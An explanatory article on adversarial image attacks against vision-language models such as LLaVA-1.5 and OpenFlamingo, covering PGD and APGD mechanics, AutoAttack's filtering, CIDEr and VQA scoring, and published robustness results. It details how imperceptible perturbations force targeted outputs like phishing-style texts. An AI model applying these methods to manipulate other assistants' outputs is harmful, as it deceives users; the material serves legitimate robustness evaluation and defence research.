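# Testing vision-language models with image attacks: multi-stage projected gradient attacks and sample filtering

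## How captioning and question answering models are attacked and scored

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. Very small changes to the image can make the model's output wrong. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) altered a photograph of grazing horses by at most one brightness level out of 255 at any pixel, and the model's caption changed from a herd of horses to a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. They worried that someone could post altered pictures online, and that honest users who asked an assistant about them would get false information or a link to a malicious site.

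To test robustness, researchers take a few hundred images with human-written captions or answers and search for the small change to each image that most damages the model's output. They score the resulting text with the same measures they use on unaltered images, and the average is the robust score. Since 2024, the standard test has run several attacks in sequence, dropping an image from later attacks once its score has collapsed.

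### From pixels to text

Most open vision-language models connect an existing image encoder to an existing language model through a smaller trained part. The encoder is often CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar vectors. *Flamingo*, a 2022 model from DeepMind, set a pattern that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes as a frozen language model with learned visual adapters. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, the two models that robustness researchers attacked most in early work, differ mainly in the connecting part. Both date from 2023, and much stronger models exist now, but the attack requires a model's weights, and the weights of these two are public.

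LLaVA has the simpler connection. CLIP's encoder cuts a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into squares of 14 by 14, which makes 576 squares, and computes a vector for each. In the first LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, multiplied each vector by a trained matrix:

$$H = W \cdot Z, \qquad Z = g(x)$$

Here *x* is the image, *g* the encoder, *Z* its output vectors and *W* the matrix. The vectors in *H* have the same length as the word vectors of the language model, Vicuna, so Vicuna receives the image as a sequence of extra "words" alongside the question. For version 1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the image resolution to 336 pixels (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The 7-billion-parameter version has 24 layers in the encoder and 32 in Vicuna, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*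 (2026).

*OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) is an open copy of *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022). It passes image information to the language model through cross-attention instead of placing it in the word sequence. The 9-billion-parameter version joins the image encoder CLIP to a language model called MPT-7B. A small network, the Perceiver resampler, condenses the encoder's output into a fixed number of vectors (64 in the original design). Extra cross-attention layers, one for every fourth layer of MPT-7B, then bring these vectors into the text. Each text position supplies a query, and each image vector supplies a key and a value. The text position receives a weighted average of the values, with the largest weights on the vectors whose keys best match its query. *Flamingo* also multiplies each new layer's output by a gate, tanh(α), where α is a trained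 number that starts at zero. At the start of training, the language model therefore works exactly as it did before the layers were added.

Both designs can be attacked in much the same way, because every operation between the pixels and the word probabilities has a derivative and both models use CLIP's encoder with its original weights. Either model can also be defended by replacing CLIP with a robust encoder, trained on attacked images so that its output changes little, without retraining the rest of the model.

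### The loss

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text *y* of *m* tokens, given the image *x* and the prompt *z*, is the product of the single steps:

$$p(y \mid x, z) = \prod_{l=1}^{m} p(y_l \mid y_{<l},\, x,\, z)$$

The attack takes one reference, meaning one of the human-written captions or answers supplied with the image, and computes its negative log-likelihood:

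$$L(x, y) = -\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p(y_l \mid y_{<l},\, x,\, z)$$

Suppose the reference answer is "light blue" and the model gives "light" a probability of 0.5 and then "blue" a probability of 0.8. The product is 0.4 and the loss is 0.92. If a change to the image lowers the two probabilities to 0.05 and 0.6, the product drops to 0.03 and the loss rises to 3.51.

Training lowers this same quantity by adjusting the weights, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The chain rule gives the gradient of *L* with respect to each pixel value by working back through the language model, the connecting part and the encoder. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 such values (three colours per pixel), and a single backward pass computes the slope of the loss with respect to all of them.

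The model doesn't generate any text during the attack. The attacker feeds in the reference and reads off the probability of each token given the reference tokens before it. The researcher lets the model write freely only after the attack has finished. OpenFlamingo does this by beam search, keeping the three most probable partial texts at each step. The attack therefore optimises the probability of the reference, but the test scores the text the model writes. An altered image can make one reference very improbable, as the attack intended, while the model still writes a good paraphrase of it and gets a high score.

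### What the attacker may do

The tests assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker can use the model's weights and gradients, as anyone who downloads an open model can. The results are also relevant to closed models, because altered images often work on models other than the one they were made for. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) made attacked images using OpenFlamingo and gave them to LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA's caption score on the COCO dataset fell from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5 on the attacked ones, even though the two systems use different language models and connect them to the image encoder differently.

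The second assumption is a limit on the change, the perturbation budget ε. Researchers mostly use the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

With ε = 4/255, an attack can raise or lower each red, green or blue value by at most four of its 255 brightness steps. It can change any number of values, and normally changes nearly all of them. Schlarmann and colleagues describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and changes of 4/255 as visible to an attentive user. Work on jailbreaks often allows 16/255 or more, because the user is the attacker and doesn't need to hide the changes.

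In an untargeted attack the aim is to make the output wrong in any way, and the attacker maximises the loss of a correct reference *y*:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y)$$

In a targeted attack the attacker picks a text ŷ, say "Sell your stocks", and minimises its loss so that it becomes the most probable output:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, \hat{y})$$

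A targeted attack usually counts as successful only if the output contains the exact chosen text, a far stricter requirement than making a caption worse. Robust scores come mainly from untargeted attacks.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to search for δ is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an untargeted attack the steps go uphill:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

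The step size is α. The projection Π keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and within the valid brightness range. For a targeted attack, a minus sign replaces the plus sign and ŷ replaces *y*.

The update uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget limits each value's change separately. For a small step, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each value's slope times its change. If no value may change by more than α, the loss rises most when every value moves by the full α in the direction of its own slope. The total rise is then about α times the sum of the absolute slopes. That sum has more than 300,000 terms, so even a tiny α can raise the loss substantially.

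If an attack has a step size of 3/255 and a budget of 4/255, the budget limits a red value of 120, on the scale from 0 to 255, to the range 116 to 124.

- Step 1: the gradient at this value is positive, so the value rises by 3 to 123. That lies inside the range and the projection leaves it alone.
- Step 2: the attacker computes a new gradient on the altered image. It is still positive, the value rises to 126, and the projection brings it back to 124.

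If the gradient had turned negative at the second step, the value would have gone back to 120. A value that starts at 253 can range from 249 to 255, because 255 is the maximum brightness.

The attack can fail if the step size α is poorly chosen. Large steps can make the perturbation swing back and forth across the allowed range, while small ones may not make enough progress before the iterations run out. Most tests of vision-language models therefore use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets the step size automatically.

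### Four datasets and their references

COCO is a collection of everyday photographs that researchers gathered from Flickr by searching for pairs of common objects. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, added five captions per image, and 40 per image for a subset of 5,000 test images. Flickr30k also consists of Flickr photographs with five captions each. VQAv2 consists of open-ended, short-answer questions about images. Each question has ten reference answers, each from a different person (*Component Analysis for Visual Question Answering Architectures*, 2020). TextVQA also has ten answers per question, but its questions are about pictures that contain writing.

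Schlarmann and colleagues measured these scores on unaltered images:

| Dataset | References | Score | OpenFlamingo-9B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 5 captions | CIDEr | 79.7 | 115.5 |
| Flickr30k | 5 captions | CIDEr | 60.1 | 77.5 |
| VQAv2 | 10 answers | VQA accuracy, % | 48.5 | 74.5 |
| TextVQA | 10 answers | VQA accuracy, % | 23.8 | 37.1 |

Clean scores vary with the test set-up. LLaVA-1.5's developers reported a clean score of 58.2% on TextVQA for the same model size. A robust score can only be interpreted alongside the clean score from the same paper.

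### CIDEr

CIDEr measures how far a caption shares its wording with the references. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, break each sentence into n-grams, which are runs of one to four consecutive words, and give each n-gram *k* in a sentence *s* a weight:

$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)} \cdot \log\frac{|I|}{N_k}$$

Here *h* is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the sentence, |*I*| is the number of images in the dataset, and *N* is the number of images with the n-gram in at least one reference. A word that appears in the references for every image gets a weight of zero, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. Rare words such as "giraffe" therefore count for much more than common ones such as "standing". In a set of 500 images, the logarithm is 4.6 for a word that appears in the references for five images and 0.69 for one that appears in the references for half of them.

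The weights for all n-grams of length *n* form a vector. The score for that length is the average cosine similarity between the vector of the caption *c* and those of its *m* references, and the final score averages the four lengths:

$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(c, S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}, \qquad \mathrm{CIDEr} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\mathrm{CIDEr}_n$$

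The COCO evaluation server uses a variant, CIDEr-D, that is harder to game. It limits the credit for repeating a word and multiplies each term by

$$10 \cdot e^{-(l(c) - l(s_j))^2 / (2 \cdot 6^2)}$$

where *l* is the length of a sentence. A caption 12 words longer than its reference keeps about 14% of its credit. An attack that makes the model ramble will lower the score for that reason alone, whatever the words are.

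Papers on vision-language models multiply the CIDEr score by 100. On that scale, new human captions scored 85.4 when Chen and colleagues compared them with five references for each COCO image. LLaVA-1.5 scores higher, at 115.5, because its captions are closer to the typical wording, not because it describes pictures better than people do. Schlarmann and Hein write that CIDEr has no fixed upper bound, though the CIDEr-D formula implies a maximum of 1,000, for a caption identical to all its references. To estimate the bottom of the scale, they shuffled 1,000 human captions among the COCO images a hundred times and got an average score of 3.0. A robust score near 3 therefore means that the captions match their images about as well as captions taken from other pictures.

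### VQA accuracy

For questions, *VQA* (2015) introduced a score that depends on how many of the ten annotators gave the model's answer *a*:

$$\mathrm{acc}(a) = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of annotators who gave } a}{3},\ 1\right)$$

The official evaluation code adds a step. To make machine scores comparable with human ones, it leaves out each annotator in turn, applies the formula to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results, as VQA's *Results Format Overview* explains. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) has the averaged version in full:

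$$\mathrm{Acc}(a) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq k}\mathbb{1}[a = y_j]\right)$$

Suppose six annotators say "blue", three say "navy" and one says "teal", and the model answers "navy". Each of the ten rounds leaves out a different annotator. In three rounds, that annotator said "navy", so two matches remain and the score is 2/3. In the other seven, all three matches remain and the score is 1. The average is (3 × 2/3 + 7 × 1)/10 = 0.9. "Blue" would score 1, because at least five matches always remain. "Teal" would score 1/3 in nine rounds and 0 in the tenth, for an average of 0.3. *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that an answer scores 1 if it matches four or more annotators, 0.9 if it matches three, 0.6 for two and 0.3 for one.

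Before comparing answers, the scoring code converts them to lowercase, removes articles and most punctuation, and turns number words into digits. The answers must then match exactly, so "The shirt is blue" scores zero when the annotators wrote "blue". This is why the LLaVA developers end such prompts by asking for a single word or phrase. Exact matching also means an attack can reduce the score on a question to zero by changing only the form of the answer, even if the model still identifies the colour correctly.

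Scoring can also miss an attack's effect. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) found that for more than 13% of the yes/no questions in the first VQA dataset, more than three annotators answered "yes" and more than three answered "no". Either answer to these questions gets full marks, so an attack that flips the model from one to the other does not lower its score.

### Why a robust score is only an upper bound

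What a robustness test would ideally report for an image is the lowest score that any permitted change could cause:

$$S^*(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} S\big(M(x + \delta)\big)$$

*M(x + δ)* is the text the model writes for the altered image, and *S* is its CIDEr score or VQA accuracy. Finding this minimum by trying every possible image is infeasible. Even counting only whole brightness steps, a budget of 4/255 allows nine settings for most of the 338,688 values, so the number of possible images has over 320,000 digits. An attack tries a few hundred or a few thousand of them and returns the last one, whose score is either equal to the true minimum or above it.

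A low robust score shows that the model is vulnerable, since the damaging images exist and anyone can check them, but a high score may mean either that the model resists small changes or that the search was poor. A search can be poor because of too few iterations, a badly chosen step size, rounding errors in the gradient, or a reference that the model can abandon while still writing a good caption. Running a second attack and keeping the lower score for each image can only bring the measured score closer to the true one.

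The measured score depends heavily on the number of attack iterations. Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo on 100 COCO images with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and measured a CIDEr score of 73.9 after one iteration, 38.6 after ten, 19.4 after a hundred and 7.5 after 5,000. Stopping at ten iterations could have made the model look fairly robust. In targeted attacks, too few iterations understate the success rate. At 2/255, Schlarmann and colleagues got LLaVA-1.5 to output their chosen texts in 59.3% of cases with 500 iterations and in every case with 10,000.

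The single attack's overestimate of robustness is largest for defended models, where accurate measurement matters most. When OpenFlamingo used a robust encoder, a single attack at 4/255 lowered its COCO score to 55.6, roughly three quarters of the clean score, while the multi-stage attack lowered it to 21.7. With the original, undefended CLIP encoder, the two attacks gave scores of 2.9 and 1.1, so testing the single attack only on that model would not have revealed the problem.

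## Automatic step sizes and skipping broken images in classifier tests, 2020 to 2022

APGD and the practice of dropping broken images both come from tests of image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier's robust accuracy is the percentage of test images it still labels correctly under attack. By 2020, researchers had published dozens of defences that seemed to keep robust accuracy high. Most of the papers had measured it only with PGD or a weaker attack, and stronger attacks later broke many of the defences.

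Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested 49 defended classifiers with one fixed set of attacks, which they did not tune to any model. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was over 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and over 30 points for eight. Robust accuracy fell from a published 64.25% to zero for one classifier of handwritten digits, and from 66.9% to 26.9% for a classifier of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The only published figure that the re-test did not lower came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts and 200 iterations, which took far more computation than the re-test.

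The new figures also changed the ranking of defences. A 2018 model by Madry and colleagues, which was trained on attacked images (adversarial training), scored 44.0% on CIFAR-10, three points below its published figure. Five newer classifiers with published figures between 57% and 69% scored below 37%.

### The trouble with a fixed step size

One problem with PGD was its fixed step size, because the best step differs from model to model. Croce and Hein ran PGD at several step sizes, each with 100 iterations and five restarts. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 17.0% with a step of a tenth of the budget ε and 4.4% with a step of 2ε. On another model the smaller step worked better, reducing robust accuracy to 1.9%, compared with 9.7% for the larger step.

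More iterations don't make up for a bad step size, because the loss tends to level off early. PGD also keeps the same step size throughout, whether or not the loss is still rising.

### How APGD works

APGD leaves the user one setting, the number of iterations. It starts with a step size η of 2ε, which is wide enough to carry any pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step, *z*, and then mixes it with the previous move:

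$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + 0.75\,(z^{t+1} - x^{t}) + 0.25\,(x^{t} - x^{t-1})\big)$$

The last term is called momentum. It stops the large early steps from throwing pixel values back and forth across the whole range. Take a red value of 120 with a budget of 4 brightness steps, so that η starts at 8:

- Step 1: the gradient is positive. There is no previous move yet, so APGD takes the plain PGD step to 128, and the projection brings it back to 124.
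- Step 2: the gradient turns negative. Plain PGD would jump to 116, at the other end of the range. APGD takes three quarters of that move (−6) and adds a quarter of the previous one (+1), which gives 119.
- Step 3: the gradient is still negative. The two terms now point the same way and the value reaches 116.

APGD reviews the step size at set checkpoints. The first is at iteration 0. If *g*<sub>i</sub> is the gap before checkpoint *i*, as a share of a run of *N* iterations, then checkpoint *j* falls at iteration

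$$w_j = \big\lceil N\,(g_1 + \dots + g_j) \big\rceil, \qquad g_1 = 0.22, \qquad g_{i+1} = \max(g_i - 0.03,\ 0.06)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Croce and Hein give an equivalent rule without listing the checkpoints themselves. With 100 iterations, the first gap is 22 iterations and each later gap is three shorter, down to a minimum of six. The checkpoints therefore fall at 0, 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

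At each checkpoint after the start, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At iteration 22, this means 16 or fewer of the 22 steps.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

The check on the highest loss detects an attack that is cycling. If the loss rises for four steps, drops back on the fifth and then repeats the pattern, 80% of the steps are successful but the highest loss stops increasing.

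After halving the step size, APGD resumes from the altered image with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps search only nearby, so it makes sense to start from the best image found. At the end, APGD returns the highest-loss image, even if later steps moved away from it. In a 100-iteration run, at most seven halvings can affect the search, because the check at iteration 99 comes too late. Seven halvings would reduce the step size from 2ε to ε/64.

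The checkpoints scale with the length of the run. With 1,000 iterations, the step size stays at 2ε until at least iteration 220, so the first 100 iterations differ from a complete 100-iteration run. The loss rises more slowly in a longer run but ends higher. A paper that reports an APGD result therefore needs to include the iteration count. The Torchattacks software library runs APGD for 10 iterations by default, a tenth of what Croce and Hein used in their main tests.

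### Where cross-entropy fails

The automatic step size accounts for only a small part of the largest drops in robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested attacks on 43 classifiers using the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-likelihood of the correct class. The fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best lowered average robust accuracy to 54.8%, and APGD, which sets its step size automatically, lowered it to 54.0%. Changing the loss and combining different kinds of attack lowered accuracy much more on some models.

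A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the correct class has a logit of 9 and two others have 6 and 3, the correct class gets a probability of 0.95. If the designer multiplies all the logits by 100, the classifier makes the same decisions, but the runner-up's probability falls to about 10<sup>−130</sup>. A 32-bit number can't hold a value that small, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy then also becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

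Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), does not depend on the scale of the logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z*<sub>y</sub> is the logit of the correct class, and *z*<sub>(1)</sub> and *z*<sub>(3)</sub> are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example the loss is −(9 − 6)/(9 − 3) = −0.5, and multiplying the logits by 100 does not change it. The loss becomes positive once a wrong class has the largest logit.

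On one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, APGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 79.7%. A targeted version of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class at a time, reduced it to 41.2%.

### AutoAttack's sequence

Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two existing attacks and named the package AutoAttack. The standard version runs them in a fixed order:

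| Order | Attack | Method | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD, cross-entropy | Lowers the probability of the correct class | 100 iterations |
| 2 | APGD, targeted DLR | Pushes towards nine wrong classes, one at a time | 9 × 100 iterations |
| 3 | FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that gives a wrong class | 9 × 100 iterations |
| 4 | Square Attack | Changes random squares and keeps changes that help, without gradients | Up to 5,000 tries |

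The original DLR and FAB attacks were untargeted. In August 2020, Croce and Hein (2020) replaced them with targeted versions in *AutoAttack*, the code release for their paper, to make the test faster, more accurate and practical for datasets with many classes.

The attacks often break different images. On the CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, the strongest single attack left robust accuracy at 29.1%. The combined figure of 26.9% is lower because an image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

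*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that each attack in AutoAttack after the first runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to break. This is the origin of sample filtering. RobustBench is a public ranking of defended classifiers, and it spread the method widely by using AutoAttack as its standard test. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness.

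The amount of work filtering saves depends on the model. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) counted forward and backward passes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On the most robust model tested, the first three attacks succeeded on 32.2% of the images. Because Square Attack ran only on the remaining 67.8%, it added an average of 3,393 passes per image, below its limit of 5,000. On a model whose defence relies on making gradients uninformative, the first three attacks succeeded on 75.6% of the images, and Square Attack added an average of 551 passes.

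Melis and colleagues also question whether testing ordinary defended models requires all four attacks. On the most robust model, FAB and Square Attack more than quadrupled the running time without breaking any more images. On the model with uninformative gradients, however, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

### Why skipping costs nothing for a classifier

Let *c*<sub>i,a</sub> be 1 if the classifier still labels image *i* correctly after attack *a*, and 0 if it doesn't. The robust accuracy over *n* images is the average of the worst results:

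$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a c_{i,a}$$

If one attack makes the classifier wrong on image *i*, the minimum for that image is 0. Later attacks can't change that minimum, so running them on the image would leave *R* unchanged. The order of the attacks doesn't affect *R* either, but running fast, effective attacks first saves time.

The argument depends on taking the minimum across attacks for each image before averaging. Suppose each of a hundred attacks breaks a different one of a hundred images. Each attack has an error rate of 1%, so a table of accuracy under each attack would suggest a robust accuracy of 99%, even though an attacker who can choose among the attacks breaks every image. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) used this kind of case to argue for "attack bundling", which picks the strongest attack for each image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommended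 reporting results image by image.

The classifier must also give the same answer every time it receives the same image. If its answers vary randomly, it may get an image wrong once by chance, and dropping the image at that point could make the model look weaker than it is. RobustBench excludes such models. When Croce and Hein tested some in 2020, they classified each altered image five times and, for each original, kept the altered version that the model got wrong most often. Randomness in the attack matters less. Dropping some images can change the random starting points for the others, but this shifts the result only by chance, as repeating the test would.

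Skipping broken images gives the same result as running all four attacks on every image, but that result is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. For one CIFAR-10 model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack measured 18.5%. The RobustBench team then ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one and got 7.4%. They added an automatic warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, since this suggests that the gradients are misleading.

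Dropping the images that are hardest to break does not have the same guarantee. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) does this to save time. At each restart, it ranks the images by loss, stops attacking those with the lowest loss and gives the others more iterations. A dropped image counts as robust even if a few more iterations would have broken it, so each one may raise the measured robust accuracy above what a full run would give. The method can still beat a plain attack that uses the same amount of compute, because it concentrates on the images it is more likely to break.

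### What a graded score would need

For captions and answers, each image has a graded score *s*<sub>i,a</sub> instead of a 0 or 1. Skipping images still doesn't change the overall score, as long as that score is an average of separate image scores and no later attack could lower a skipped image's score further.

The worst combined result of several attacks is harder to find when the overall score isn't a simple average over images. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) ran three attacks on every image to test segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. For average pixel accuracy, they could keep the lowest score for each image. Mean intersection over union, the other common measure, counts correct and incorrect pixels across the whole test set before dividing, so the most damaging version of one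 image can depend on which versions are chosen for the others. Because finding the most damaging combination was infeasible, they started with the single strongest attack and swapped in other versions image by image until the score stopped falling.

CIDEr and VQA accuracy avoid this difficulty because both average scores over individual images or questions. CIDEr's word weights come from the human references, so changing one caption doesn't affect the score of another.

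The requirement that no later attack can lower the score is harder to meet, because the only way to guarantee it without running those attacks is to drop an image only when its score reaches the lowest possible value. An image with a VQA accuracy of 0 is safe to drop, but one that scores 0.3 could still fall to 0. A later attack could also lower a caption's CIDEr score from 2 to 0, so dropping that image early can leave the reported average slightly too high.

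## The first tests with one reference and one long attack, 2023

Researchers had attacked captioning systems since at least 2018, but those systems used older and much smaller networks. In August 2023, Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo-9B with the methods from the classifier tests. They replaced the class label with a human-written caption or answer and ran one long APGD attack on every image. They presented the work at a workshop of the computer vision conference ICCV.

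### The set-up

Schlarmann and Hein sampled 1,000 images from each of four datasets. They took captions from COCO and Flickr30k, and questions from OK-VQA, which requires knowledge from outside the picture, and VizWiz, whose questions were asked by blind people. They ran every attack in single precision for 500 iterations, the most their computing resources allowed, with a perturbation budget of 1/255 or 4/255.

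They made one change to APGD, cutting the initial step size from 2ε to ε because they found that this strengthened the attack. A step of ε is half the width of a pixel value's allowed range.

For each image, Schlarmann and Hein sampled one of the five captions and maximised the loss on that caption only. For questions, they sampled one of the annotators' answers.

VizWiz needed an extra rule because its photographs are sometimes too poor to answer from, and often one of the ten annotators wrote "unanswerable" while others gave an accurate answer. Suppose eight annotators wrote "tomato soup" and two wrote "unanswerable". An attack that used "unanswerable" as its reference would only make the model less likely to give that answer, and the model could still answer "tomato soup" and get full marks. Schlarmann and Hein therefore sampled from the other answers unless more than half of the ten were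 "unanswerable".

After finishing a caption, OpenFlamingo also tended to repeat the word "Output:" from its prompt and add more text. The researchers cut everything from the repeated word onwards so that they scored only the first caption.

### Scores under attack

The attack destroyed most of the model's performance on all four datasets, even at the smaller budget:

| Dataset | Score | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 |
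|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | CIDEr | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
| Flickr30k | CIDEr | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |
| OK-VQA | VQA accuracy, % | 34.72 | 1.92 | 1.14 |
| VizWiz | VQA accuracy, % | 17.94 | 3.05 | 2.06 |

The clean COCO score is higher than the 79.7 that Schlarmann and colleagues reported for OpenFlamingo-9B in 2024. One reason may be that the later clean test used all available images instead of a sample of 1,000.

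At 1/255, the attacked captions were still mostly fluent English, but they described things that weren't in the image. The model captioned a plane taking off as "Abe Vigoda watching the Super Bowl", and a toilet covered in graffiti as two men cleaning an underwater oil spill. At 4/255, some captions were no longer fluent either. For a group of giraffes in a zoo, the model wrote "spider web" over and over.

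These results are for a model given only the image it has to describe. OpenFlamingo can also take captioned example images before that image, and Schlarmann and Hein repeated the test with four of them. The examples raised the clean COCO score to 94.56 but gave almost no protection. Attacking only the image to be described, at 1/255, still reduced the score to 11.30, and attacking the examples as well reduced it to 11.09.

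The attack still worked when Schlarmann and Hein kept only the largest 60% of the pixel changes and set the rest to zero. The COCO score was then 24.99 at 1/255 and 3.65 at 4/255, far below the clean score.

### Comparison with shuffled captions

The shuffled human captions described earlier scored 3.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.81, and give a practical floor for the COCO results.

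At 4/255, OpenFlamingo's score of 1.69 is below that floor of 3.01. A human caption taken from another photograph scores higher than the model's own caption, probably because a shuffled caption is still a typical COCO sentence. It has phrases such as "a man" or "on a table" that many references contain, while a sentence about an armadillo riding an armadillo has few of them. The difference between the two scores is therefore a poor measure of how much of the image the model still recognizes. At both scores, the text has essentially nothing to do with the image. The floor applies only to COCO, since Flickr30k has different captions and word weights.

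The score of 9.59 at 1/255 is harder to interpret. Nearly every caption could have kept a few correct words, or about 8% of the images could have kept their full clean score while the rest fell to the level of shuffled captions (0.08 × 84 + 0.92 × 3 ≈ 9.5). The average doesn't show which happened, but the two cases require different attacks. In the second case, most images need no further work, and the attacker should use the remaining computation on the few that kept their score.

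### The effect of more iterations

To see how much the length of the attack mattered, Schlarmann and Hein varied it on 100 COCO images at 1/255. They measured both the untargeted score and the success rate of a targeted attack:

| Iterations | Untargeted: CIDEr | Targeted: success, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0 |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0 |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12 |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69 |
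| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83 |

The untargeted score at 500 iterations is 15.72, well above the 9.59 in the main test with the same settings. The two tests used different samples, and 100 images is a small sample, so only the trend within the table is reliable. The untargeted score falls quickly at first and then more slowly, but it does not level off, and it halves between 500 and 5,000 iterations. The main test used 500 iterations, so a longer attack would probably have lowered its scores at 1/255 further.

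The targeted attack starts much more slowly. It usually has to make each token of the chosen text the most probable one in turn, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with almost any wrong text. The success rate also doesn't count partial progress. One wrong word makes the attack fail, so the loss on the chosen text can fall for a hundred iterations while the success rate stays near zero.

A later experiment found a similar difference in speed on another model. Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, altered photographs within a perturbation budget of 16/255 so that BLIP-2 would answer "Unknown" to questions that invade privacy. Their targeted attack levelled off after about 600 iterations. An untargeted version, which only had to change the answer, converged about 20 times faster but ended with a slightly lower success rate.

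### Targeted attacks and their cost

The difficulty of a targeted attack depends heavily on the chosen text. With 500 iterations at 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein got OpenFlamingo to write "Please reset your password" for 51.66% of images, but "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" for only 4.00%. At 4/255, the rates rose to 100% and 83.80%.

Length explains part of the gap. If each word had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 52% for four words would imply about 27% for eight. The measured rate was 4%, so the wording must matter too.

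The 2024 follow-up on LLaVA-1.5 supports this. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target texts on 25 images each, at 2/255. The 59.3% success rate mentioned earlier is the average across these texts with 500 iterations. The rate ranged from 7 in 25 for a line of code that would send an email to 25 in 25 for "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore", which is longer than the text about vaccination. With 10,000 iterations, every text worked on every image. At 4/255, 500 iterations were enough for that, so a larger perturbation budget can make up for fewer iterations.

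An attack of 10,000 iterations takes about two hours per image on an A100, a data-centre GPU, according to the instructions in *RobustVLM*, the code release for the follow-up. The follow-up tested five image encoders at two budgets on 150 images each, or 1,500 attacks, which would take about 3,000 GPU-hours at that rate. *AdPO* (2025), which proposes a training method for more robust models, still uses 10,000 iterations for its targeted attacks on LLaVA-1.5.

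The extra iterations matter most when a defence appears to work. Four of the five encoders in the follow-up were robust, and when any of these replaced the original CLIP, no attack at 2/255 succeeded, even after 10,000 iterations. At 4/255, attacks succeeded in 5 and 3 of the 150 cases against the two encoders trained against changes of 2/255, and in none against the two trained against 4/255. A success rate of zero after only 500 iterations would have been much weaker evidence that the defence worked, since the same attack had failed in two in five cases on an undefended model.

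At 2/255, an untargeted attack lowered LLaVA's COCO captioning score from 102.4 to 57.1, even with one of the encoders that had resisted every targeted attack. So an attacker who failed to make the model output a particular web address could often still have made its description wrong.

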